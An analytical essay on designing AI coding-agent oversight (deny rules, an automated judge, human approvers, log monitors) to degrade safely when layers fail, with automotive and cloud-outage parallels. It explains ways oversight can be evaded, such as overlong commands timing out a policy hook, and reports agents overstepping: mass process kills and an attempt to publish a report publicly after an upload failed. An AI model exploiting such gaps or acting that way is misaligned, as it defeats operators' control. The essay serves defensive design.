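# Designing graceful degradation for AI systems when oversight partially fails

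## Oversight layers and the ways they fail

Graceful degradation means designing a system so that it keeps doing part of its job safely after a component fails. With AI agents, the component that fails may be the oversight, while the agent itself works normally. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan a step, carry it out with software tools, take in the result and plan the next step. Operators add oversight layers, which are mechanisms that can block, correct or report the agent's actions. When one of these layers fails, the agent usually keeps editing files and running commands, with fewer safeguards to stop its mistakes from affecting the outside world.

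### A coding agent with four layers

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent on its source code repository. An engineer asks it to do a task, such as fix a failing test or clean up old branches, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs shell commands until it finishes. The agent works under four layers of oversight.

| Layer | Its input | When it acts | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
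| Fixed deny rules | The proposed command, as written | Before the action, at once | Block |
| Automated judge | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Before the action, after a short delay | Block |
| Human approver | The proposed command, plus what the person knows | Before the action, once someone answers | Block or correct |
| Log monitor | The record of the whole session | After the action | Report, and perhaps stop later actions |

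The arrangement follows Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose documentation describes in some detail what happens when a check fails.

A deny rule blocks commands that match a pattern, such as any command beginning with `git push`, which sends code to a shared server. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the guide to what Claude Code may do without asking, deny rules apply even in the mode that turns off most other checks. But a rule matches only the text of a command, so it doesn't stop a script that has the same effect under another name. Companies can write more elaborate rules as scripts, called hooks, that Claude Code runs at set moments.

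The automated judge is a second language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages: a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower pass with written reasoning over whatever the filter flagged. The designers remove the agent's explanations from the judge's input, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision, and the results of the agent's tools, so that hostile text on a web page never reaches it. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the engineer never mentioned that job, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

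A human approver may know things that no other layer receives as input, such as that a colleague is still using the branch the agent is about to delete. But in Claude Code's automatic mode, the person hears about only a few actions, such as those that match an explicit "ask" rule and those that come up after the judge has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

There is less public evidence about the log monitor. The closest source is Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which mentions a safety pipeline that flags sessions for review. Anthropic took flagged sessions from May and June 2026 and had a model grade each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. This is a good way to learn how often things go wrong, but it could not restore anything those sessions had destroyed.

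### Preventive and after-the-fact oversight

Hooks show the difference between preventing an action and reporting it. A company can set the same script to run before or after an agent's command. Anthropic specifies that a refusal before the command runs blocks it, while a refusal afterward only sends the agent a message, because the command has already run.

After-the-fact oversight is good enough when someone can undo the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. Claude Code's design relies on the same distinction. File edits inside the project mostly skip the judge, because version control keeps the old text and an engineer can review the changes later. If a command wipes a production database, even a perfect log monitor can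 only report the loss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people have to assess the work while it is under way.

The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't distinguish between people who can stop an action and people who only review it afterward. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists points at which a person might be involved: approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of actions, intervening, inspecting the finished product, or investigating an incident. The phrase covers both an engineer who is asked to approve a file's deletion and one who reads about it the next morning, though only the first can prevent it.

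A monitor that checks the log seconds after each action cannot stop the agent from wrongly deleting a first file, but it may prevent the next forty deletions. A slower monitor prevents less harm, even if all its reports are correct, because the agent completes more actions before the monitor checks the log.

### Five forms of partial failure

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, defines an oversight failure as the collapse of the arrangements for monitoring a system and intervening when it goes wrong, so that harmful or incorrect outcomes get through "despite a supervisor being nominally responsible for catching them". The clause about nominal responsibility is useful because it covers a reviewer who is present but approves everything. But the definition also refers to outcomes, and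 designers cannot wait for those because, as the study notes, overloaded oversight can persist silently long before any particular failure gets through.

Designers should therefore define partial failure by the state of the oversight layers. In a *partial failure*, some layers are lost or weakened while others, and the agent, keep working. This can happen in five ways, all of which can affect the coding agent.

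A layer is **absent** when it gives no answer. In Claude Code, some absent checks block the agent's action and others let it proceed. If the model behind the automated judge goes down mid-session, the engineer gets an error that the model is "temporarily unavailable, so auto mode cannot determine the safety of" the action. Where the check runs on a server and returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, which is called failing closed. If someone mistypes the path to a policy script used as a hook, the script never runs, and Anthropic documents that by default the action goes ahead on most events, which is called failing open. A company that wants the action blocked instead must set an option to block on failure.

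A layer is **late** when its answer arrives after it could have made a difference. Suppose the company's policy script looks up each database command in a register of live systems, and the register is slow to respond. When the script reaches its time limit (ten minutes by default for this kind of hook), Claude Code cancels it, discards its output and passes the command on to the remaining checks, even if the script was about to reject it. Claude Code is stricter about late human answers in at least one case. If the agent tries to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home folder, in automatic mode, the terminal prompt waits two minutes for an answer, and then Claude Code refuses the deletion.

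An **overloaded** layer still responds on time, but each request gets too little attention. For example, an engineer who receives an agent's hundredth approval request of the day clicks yes without reading it. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this is weak evidence of overload on its own because most of the commands are probably harmless. Reid and colleagues describe a decline in which people come to trust automated output and stop keeping their own picture of the task, and then repeated requests wear down their scrutiny until they approve by reflex. They recommend setting a maximum review load per person and slowing or pausing agents when the load exceeds it.

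A **silently wrong** layer responds promptly and appears to be working, but its answers are wrong. Early in a long session, the engineer tells the agent not to push any code until she has reviewed it. The judge treats this as a boundary and blocks every push. Hours later, the software shortens the conversation to save space, which is called compaction, and her message is lost. Anthropic warns that a boundary can disappear this way because the judge rereads the transcript at each check and doesn't store the rule separately. The judge keeps returning verdicts, but it may allow the next push.

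People can fail in the same way without being tired or rushed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They tested the code and reviewed its results but missed the one check that could have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed level across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

A layer has partially failed when its miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through, has risen above the level at which the operator agreed to rely on it. This happens for pushes once the engineer's instruction has vanished. An ordinary miss is not a partial failure, because every layer lets some dangerous actions through even at its best.

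Finally, someone may have **switched off** a layer on purpose. Claude Code has a mode that bypasses permission checks, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in it. An engineer who starts in this mode loses the judge and nearly all approval prompts, but keeps the deny rules and whatever reads the logs. This is the easiest of the five forms to detect, because a setting records it, but it is also the one people have reasons to defend. Gusto, which uses Claude Code, adopted the automated judge because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards the bypass mode.

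As that case suggests, one form of failure can lead to another. People are tempted to switch off an overloaded layer, and a long enough queue makes every answer late. The distinction still matters for the response, because a program can detect a missing verdict or an expired timer by itself, but a layer that is silently wrong produces no such signal.

### Overseer, agent and tool

None of the five forms involves a fault in the agent, but agents fail too. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it does more than the user wanted in an effort to help, misjudges how far the effects will reach, is hijacked by planted instructions, or pursues a goal of its own. In one incident inside the company, Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs using hundreds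 of GPUs. The agent had failed, but the judge flagged the commands before they ran. If the judge instead goes down for an hour while the agent runs harmless tests, nobody is hurt. Unsupervised harm generally requires both to fail at once, so an operator can learn little from a harmless outage about whether the arrangement was safe.

Much of the work on agent safety concerns failures in the agent rather than in its oversight. Partnership on AI, for example, recommends automated monitors that track an agent's behaviour and either halt the agent or alert a person when something looks wrong, which assumes that the monitors themselves are working.

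The two kinds of failure are also not fully independent. A fast agent can overload the people reviewing it. An agent can also damage the systems that monitor it, and the judge blocks several such actions by default, including disabling automated tests, starting another agent with its approvals turned off, and writing to the session transcripts. A log monitor reads those transcripts, so its input is less protected while the judge is absent, and an operator who assumes the monitor is unaffected overestimates it as a fallback.

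Software engineers usually use "graceful degradation" to describe how a program copes with losing an ordinary tool or data source, rather than an overseer. For example, if a package server stops responding, the program uses a cached copy, and if a search service fails, the page loads without it. Reid and colleagues recommend rehearsing such losses for agents by deliberately injecting faults, including delayed responses, contradictory tool results and degraded external services. Losing a tool limits what an agent can do, and somebody soon complains that the work has stopped, whereas an agent that loses an overseer keeps all its abilities and may even work faster.

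Failure handling that works well for tools can be dangerous for oversight. Continuing when a service fails to respond is sensible if the service formats code. Claude Code's hooks run formatters and loggers as well as policy checks, which may explain why it continues by default when a hook fails, but a policy check that inherits this default provides no protection when it crashes.

Losing a tool can also lead an AI system to attempt the kind of action an overseer is meant to stop. In another of Anthropic's internal incidents, an upload to a company drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the judge denied the action. If one network fault had disabled both the drive and the judge, and the judge had been set to fail open, the report would have become public.

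### To continue or to stop

Designers have to decide what the agent may still do with the oversight that remains. If the agent continues, it may do harm that a working layer would have caught. If it stops, the company loses the work or finds it half done, which can be worse than not started. For example, the judge might become unreachable while the coding agent is moving customer records from an old database table to a new one. The agent's next command might delete the old table before anyone has checked the copy, but stopping would leave the records split between two tables, with an application that is built to read them from one.

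The harm from stopping an agent is easy to underrate because each stop looks minor. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% for its judge on the company's own traffic, and chose to have the agent try another route after a block instead of ending the session. If every false alarm ended the session, and alarms were independent, a run of 200 harmless actions would finish with probability 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 45%, so more than half of such runs would end needlessly. Stopping the agent at every brief outage of an oversight layer would end even more.

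When an automated judge is unavailable, a system can fall back on human approval, as Claude Code does at the start of a session. This shifts the whole load onto the people the judge was meant to relieve, and often no person is available. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) similarly finds the oversight provisions of the European Union's AI Act ill suited to agents, because developers intend agents to run largely without people.

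Anthropic has handled unattended runs in two different ways. In its engineering article on the judge, a run with no human present ends after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. In its current documentation, the agent keeps working after reaching that limit, though the blocked action still does not run. The newer rule prevents a few false alarms from ending a long overnight job, but it also lets an agent hijacked by a planted instruction keep trying to find a command that the judge will allow.

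## Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational systems

An agent that loses part of its oversight can stop, continue with reduced function, or continue as before. Automotive engineers face the same choice when a component breaks, and they have a term for each option. A *fail-safe* system gives up its function and moves to a safe state. A *fail-degraded* system keeps its function at reduced performance and stays safe, while a *fail-operational* system stays safe at full performance.

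### Conflicting uses of "fail-operational"

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the literature on cars and found that many papers used these terms without defining them, and that the definitions in others conflicted. Under some definitions, a fail-operational car only had to maintain a core function until it reached a defined condition, such as a stop at the roadside. One definition required full function until that point. Others required the car to continue driving normally, and one required only that the fault not create a dangerous situation. A carmaker could therefore buy a "fail-operational" steering unit expecting it to work for the rest of the journey after a fault, when the supplier had designed it to work only until the car could pull over.

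*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) uses "fail-operational" in the looser sense. In its design, the car can switch to a cheaper driving system with simpler algorithms and fewer sensors when the main one fails. A last-resort channel uses no sensors and only stops the car. The paper applies the term to the whole arrangement, but under the stricter definitions, driving on the simpler system would usually count as fail-degraded, and stopping would at best be fail-safe.

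The vagueness matters more when nobody is driving. Stolte and colleagues point out that designers of highly automated vehicles cannot count on a driver to take over after a fault, so they must specify exactly what the vehicle does. A company that runs a coding agent overnight with no reviewer has the same problem.

### Four criteria and the operability function

Stolte and colleagues classify a system with four questions, in this order:

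1. Is there a fault?
2. Can the system stay in a safe state, meaning one in which it poses no unreasonable risk?
3. Does it still provide its specified functionality?
4. If so, is its performance at least as good as it should be without a fault?

They combine the answers to questions 2 and 3 in an operability function, o(f), where f is the combination of faults present:

- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its functionality.
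- o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide its functionality.
- o(f) = −1 otherwise.

The last question compares *nominal performance*, p_nom, which engineers expect from a fault-free system, with *available performance*, p_a(f), which remains under the fault combination f. Performance can mean how much a system does, how well it does it, or how fast.

| Regime | Fault? | o(f) | Performance |
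|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | No | 1 | p_a ≥ p_nom |
| Fail-operational | Yes | 1 | p_a ≥ p_nom |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | 1 | p_a < p_nom |
| Fail-safe | Yes | 0 | Not applicable |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | −1 | Not applicable |

Safety comes before performance, so a system that runs at full performance with unreasonable risk is fail-unsafe. Stopping doesn't guarantee safety either. The minimal risk condition, which an automated car reaches after a fault, can still be too dangerous to count as a safe state.

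ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, counts only injury and damage to health as harm, not damage to property or reputation. Operators of AI agents have to adapt this definition. A coding agent rarely injures anyone, so its operator has to decide how much lost data, money or privacy would be unreasonable.

The taxonomy's main claim is that a regime applies to a system only under a particular combination of faults. Car engineers often assume that only one fault happens at a time, and a steering system that is fail-operational under that assumption may be fail-unsafe when two parts break together. To label a system fail-operational without qualification, engineers would have to know every possible combination of faults, and a single one they had not covered would make the label false. Stolte and colleagues call this "challenging to say the least".

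### Two steering motors

A simple example is steer-by-wire, in which electronics alone control the angle of the wheels. Two motors, A and B, push the steering rack left or right. A control unit works out how much torque (turning force) the car needs and divides it between the motors.

Suppose motor A develops a fault, and its safety mechanism forces its torque to zero. The motor no longer helps to steer, but it doesn't push the wrong way either. Motor A is fail-safe for this fault, with o(f) = 0.

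The regime of the whole steering system depends on how much torque motor B can supply. Suppose normal steering needs ten units. If B can supply all ten, the system is fail-operational. If B can supply only six, the system is fail-degraded as long as six units are enough to drive safely. If they are not enough, the system is fail-unsafe, even though motor A behaved as designed.

When B can supply ten units by itself, a healthy pair can supply more torque than the car needs, and this spare capacity makes the system fail-operational. Nominal performance is what the car requires, which can be less than the maximum the pair can supply.

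Stolte and colleagues also apply the taxonomy to a self-driving car with a separate emergency stop system. If the normal driving software can no longer keep the car safe, its operability is −1. The emergency system then stops the car, and the operability of the whole is 0, provided that the stopping place is safe. A third component has to switch control from the driving software to the emergency system, and it must keep working at full performance. The software that enforces blocks on a coding agent has a similar role. If it crashes along with the judge, the system can't carry out a plan to restrict the agent.

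### Sixteen combinations for the coding agent

To classify the coding agent, its operator can treat the agent and its four oversight layers as one system. The system's functionality is to carry out the coding tasks engineers give it. Its nominal performance is the range of tasks it can do, and how fast it does them, when every layer works. Stolte and colleagues measure the self-driving car's performance similarly, by the number of journeys it can still offer and the quality of each.

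If each of the four layers either works or has failed, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. One has no failures, four have a single failure, six have two, four have three, and in one every layer has failed. Here are four cases, two of which involve the same failed layer.

| Failed layers | What the agent does | o(f) | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, with unchecked commands blocked | Edits project files, but cannot run commands that need a verdict | 1 | Fail-degraded |
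| Judge, with unchecked commands allowed | Works at full speed | Probably −1 | Fail-unsafe if the other layers cannot keep the risk acceptable |
| Log monitor | Works at full speed | 1 or −1 | Fail-operational only if the other three layers keep the risk acceptable |
| Judge and human approver | Saves its work and pauses | 0 | Fail-safe if the pause leaves nothing in a dangerous state |

The log monitor is the easiest to misclassify. The arrangement looks fail-operational without it because the agent still finishes the same tasks at the same speed. If the company was relying on the monitor to interrupt a series of wrong deletions after the first one, losing it raises the risk, and the company has to either restrict deletions or accept more risk than it agreed to.

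The pause in the last row is safe if the agent was fixing a test, but probably not if it was halfway through moving the customer records. Operators therefore need to know both which layers have failed and what the agent was doing. Stolte and colleagues similarly say that engineers can judge whether a state is safe only by considering neighbouring systems, such as the drivers who must steer around a stopped car.

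Sixteen combinations is also an underestimate, because a layer can fail by being absent, late, overloaded, silently wrong or switched off. With normal working included, each of the four layers has six possible states, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations even if a layer can fail in only one way at a time. Stolte and colleagues concede that engineers may not be able to divide faults so neatly in real complex systems, and that nobody had yet validated the definitions in series production. An overloaded reviewer, for example, is hard to classify because attention declines gradually and the fault has no definite starting point.

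The taxonomy also assumes that designers have specified the system properly and accounted for its technological limits. A judge that approves a dangerous command because its model isn't good enough therefore has no fault as the taxonomy defines it. This makes the definitions most useful for layers that are absent, late or switched off.

### A second judge

A company can avoid restricting its agent whenever the judge goes down by running a second judge that takes over. The agent then keeps its full permission set, the actions it may take without further approval, and the overseer is fail-operational for that fault. With only one judge, the overseer fails and the agent has to work under tighter limits, so the system as a whole is fail-degraded. The company has to pay for the second judge all the time, though it prevents lost work only during an outage.

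A cheaper spare judge would be like the motor that supplies six units of torque. If it lets through more dangerous commands than the main judge, the judging layer is at best fail-degraded, and the company has to decide whether the agent can keep all its permissions.

Two judges give no protection against a fault they share. If both run on the same provider's servers, one outage can disable both. If compaction removes the engineer's instruction not to push code, both judges read the same shortened transcript and may approve the push. The pair is therefore fail-operational when only one judge's server fails, but can be fail-unsafe when the instruction is lost.

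### Fail-closed and fail-open checks

*Fail-closed* and *fail-open* describe whether one action goes ahead when one check returns no result. They are narrower than the regimes, which describe the condition of the whole system afterwards.

A check that fails closed can leave a system fail-degraded, fail-safe or fail-unsafe. When Claude Code blocks commands because its judge is unavailable, an agent that still has files to edit is fail-degraded. An agent that can do nothing without running a command has to stop, which is fail-safe if stopping is harmless and fail-unsafe if it interrupts a database migration. Failing open can also be harmless, for example when the missing check only formats code.

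The setting also takes effect only when a check is absent or fails to answer before a timer runs out. It has no effect on a layer that is silently wrong, because that layer still returns an answer.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Two large outages show the harm that failing closed can do. Google's Service Control software checks that each request to its cloud services is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. Google's incident report, which a customer reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes how a fault in this check spread around the world.

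On 29 May 2025 Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time, but only a particular kind of policy change could trigger the faulty part, and none happened during the rollout. On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control began to crash and restart repeatedly. Customers' requests to Google Cloud and to Google's office software, Workspace, returned errors.

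Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and disabled the faulty code everywhere within forty. But in one of the largest regions, so many restarting programs read from the same database at once that they overloaded it, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down Google's status page, so the company did not post its first report until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their monitoring because it also ran on Google Cloud. Programs that were already running were less affected. According to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, the main failure did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources.

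The new code had no proper error handling, so Service Control crashed and requests failed, which had the same effect as failing closed. Google doesn't describe the blocking as a deliberate choice. It then promised to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that the software could still serve requests when a check failed.

That promise is too broad if taken literally. Google Cloud's *Admission Control*, a guide for developers, lists authentication, authorisation and abuse status among the checks Service Control can perform. If authentication fails open, strangers may be able to read private data, which is more serious than some customers using more than their share for an hour because a quota check failed open.

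Google's technical documentation treats the quota check and the broader policy check differently. A program that requests quota "must fail-open" on server errors, and Google Cloud may deliberately send false errors so that no program comes to depend on the answer. For the policy check, programs should save earlier results and rely on them for much longer than usual during an outage. This lets known users keep working without admitting everyone, but a saved approval could also admit someone whose access Google has since withdrawn.

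### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage of 18 November to the file that its bot detector uses to score requests. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries and pushed it past a fixed limit of 200 features. The detector hit an error it had no code to handle, which also crashed Cloudflare's newer proxy (the software that passes requests on to websites). Visitors began seeing error pages at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal by 17:06.

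The older proxy stayed up but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots turned away many real visitors, while sites that ignored it were unaffected. The same bad file took other sites down, and this range of outcomes supports the claim that a regime depends on both the system and the fault.

Two other Cloudflare products show the choice between stopping and continuing. The company's email filter lost one of its sources of information about senders but kept processing mail with less accurate spam detection, and Cloudflare found no critical effect on customers. Its login service, Access, refused most new logins, which kept those users out of the applications behind it. People who had already logged in could continue. Failing open would have been reasonable for the email filter but reckless for Access, where it would have let people in without verifying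 their identity.

A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's recovery plan, concluded that when the bot detector failed, the proxy should have let requests through with a passable classification instead of dropping traffic by default. By May 2026, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* set out a more detailed policy. Where possible, a product now keeps using the last configuration that worked ("fail stale"). Otherwise, it fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Engineers chose to have the bot detector fail open.

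Failing stale would suit some oversight layers better than others. If a company's new file of deny rules is unreadable, the agent can use yesterday's file with little danger. An old verdict from the judge is much less reliable, because a colleague may have since started work on a branch that was safe to delete yesterday.

### The case for each choice

Both companies moved towards failing open for similar reasons. Most requests are legitimate, so blocking all of them to stop a small number of bad ones does certain and immediate harm. Failing closed can also delay repairs. Cloudflare's security systems kept its own staff from the tools they needed to end the outage, and the company has since built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services. More than 200 staff practised using these routes in April 2026.

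Blocking everything also tempts people to work around the check. After the outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organisations, such as whether staff had moved work to personal devices or set up new services "just for now", and whether anyone planned to undo those changes. The questions are not evidence that staff did these things, but engineers who use Claude Code face a similar temptation in its bypass mode. If a company's judge fails closed too often, its engineers may end up never turning it on.

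The case for failing closed is that some harms can't be reversed and that someone might cause the failure deliberately. An attacker who can crash a check that fails open can get past it. In Claude Code, a policy script that times out doesn't block the command, so a hijacked agent might get a forbidden command through by writing one that takes the script too long to evaluate. An agent could also do this by accident.

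The two outages probably make failing open look better than it is. A check that fails closed produces error pages within minutes and a public report from the company, whereas everything seems to work when a check fails open, and any harm may come to light weeks later or never. Google and Cloudflare also stopped work at a great many other companies at once, while a company that blocks its own agent for an hour loses an hour of work. That difference shrinks if thousands of companies depend on the same AI provider for their judge.

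A rough calculation shows why using one setting for every action is a mistake. Suppose that during an outage, blocking a harmless command wastes one minute of an engineer's time, and that one command in 10,000 would do damage that only the judge would have caught. Failing open then wastes less time only if the damage takes less than about 10,000 minutes of work to repair, or roughly a month of working days. Repairing a bad edit to a test file takes a few minutes, so blocking such edits is hard to justify. Recovering from the loss of a production database could easily take more than a month.

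### Backup and fail-safe plans in the EU AI Act

European law leaves most of this choice to developers. *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the article does not require such plans.

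*Recital 75* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that enables a system to "safely interrupt its operation" when certain anomalies occur. This closely matches o(f) = 0 in the taxonomy. A second judge would be an example of redundancy. Article 15's reference to faults in the environment is broad enough to cover a failed overseer, but the article doesn't mention degraded operation or specify what a system may do after losing part of its oversight, so developers could satisfy it in very different ways.

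These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a few days before then. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. An agent that only repairs software tests would probably fall outside both groups, while one that screens job applicants could fall within the first.

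## When stopping causes harm

The simplest rule for an agent that has lost part of its oversight is that it should stop. The argument for the rule is short:

1. An agent is riskier when part of its oversight is missing.
2. A stopped agent does no harm.
3. Therefore, an agent that loses part of its oversight should stop.

Few people would dispute that missing oversight adds risk, but stopping an AI system can also cause harm. A stopped system can endanger people who depend on it or are in its way, and a system can hurt someone while it is coming to a stop. Robotaxis (driverless taxis) have done both in San Francisco.

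The rule could still be justified by the weaker premise that stopping does less harm than carrying on. Whether that is true depends on where the system stops, what it was doing and how long it stays stopped.

### The minimal risk condition

When an automated car can't continue its trip, it tries to reach a *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The driving that gets the car there is called the minimal risk manoeuvre.

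*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that a car in a "minimal risk condition" may still be unsafe, because the definition requires only a lower risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) describes an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line. Under the simulation's assumptions, this was unsafe when another vehicle was following.

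The definition also concerns crashes, but a stopped car can do harm in other ways. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, argue that the approach assumes the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle, and they collect cases in which it could not. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, one reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas. These cases can't show how often stopping causes problems, because nobody publishes reports of harmless stops.

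### Better and worse places to stop

Several researchers have proposed ranking the places where a car could stop. In an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith lists candidates including a lane of moving traffic, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder, a parking lot and the front of a hospital emergency department. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) also argues for a hierarchy, because a car with a minor fault can reach a better place than one with a serious fault.

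The risk depends only partly on where the car stops. According to Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, Gyllenhammar and colleagues would also count how often the car makes such stops and how quickly someone resolves them. If harm is proportional to waiting time, clearing stopped cars twice as fast reduces harm as much as halving the number of stops.

Smith adds a distinction that keeps a poor design from lowering the standard. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best stop the car can manage with its driving software in its current state. The *expected* one is the stop that a working driving system should manage, given the state of the rest of the vehicle and the road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane meets both definitions, because no driving system could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the car can't detect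 whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may be the attainable condition, but it falls short of the expected one, so the driving system has failed.

Without this distinction, a car that can stop only in its lane would always achieve its own minimal risk condition. Smith concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

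### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But a car would sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it could proceed, and then wait for the reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that these staff send advice but do not drive the car, which then usually continues by itself.

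Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator a timeline of the day. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal, staff took longer to answer, and some cars sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park the cars or return them to its depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

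A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose the staff can answer 60 requests a minute but 70 arrive. After 12 minutes, 120 requests are waiting and a new one waits two minutes for an answer. After an hour, the wait is ten minutes. Waymo's real figures are unknown, since the company declined to tell city legislators its ratio of remote staff to vehicles.

*Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's public account of the outage, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The number of failures is less clear. In its summary of a city hearing in March 2026, the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, put the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500. This is almost certainly a count of stops rather than vehicles, because Waymo told the regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes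 or more. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The remaining 63 or so match the "at least 63" manual retrievals in the SFCTA's summary.

Some of these cars were blocking emergency vehicles, so even a two-minute stop could be more than the nuisance it is on most streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Other Waymos got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

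At the hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests had slowed its answers both to its cars and on the hotline. The same event had overloaded the people who could prevent a stop and those who could clear one up. Suspending the service didn't end the problem quickly, since the city received most reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 p.m.

The SFMTA, which runs the city's streets and public transport, is careful about how much of this it attributes to Waymo, because its records do not separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout. It found 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but thinks its records undercount incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

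State regulators have since made decisions about Waymo without settling what went wrong in the blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a larger service area in August, after staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during operational disruptions. San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout in its objection to the expansion, but staff ruled the objection out of scope because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for safety on public roads. In November the department ordered Waymo off California's freeways, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to encounters with construction zones.

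### Letting the cars decide

Waymo responded by giving its cars more discretion. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now also triggers an internal alert.

There is a good case for letting Waymo's cars cross at dark signals without asking staff for confirmation. The traffic code already has a rule for dark signals, and the cars had applied it thousands of times. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. In a blackout, hundreds of cars send much the same request at once, so confirmation is slowest when the city most needs the roads clear. Fewer routine requests also leave staff free to help the cars that are truly stuck. And a car that can cross without confirmation keeps moving if the mobile network fails, as several experts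 initially suspected it had.

The 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because Waymo did not report how many of them followed a confirmation from staff, or how often staff told a car to wait. If staff almost never told a car to wait, the check added little, but if they sometimes prevented a dangerous crossing, the new policy adds a risk that a count of successful crossings doesn't measure.

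Critics also doubt that a fix for dark traffic lights will help in the next emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for a catastrophic failure. Both want operators to meet further conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raises the problem of robotaxis blocking one another. Giving each car more discretion may not solve this, and someone may have to work out which car to move first.

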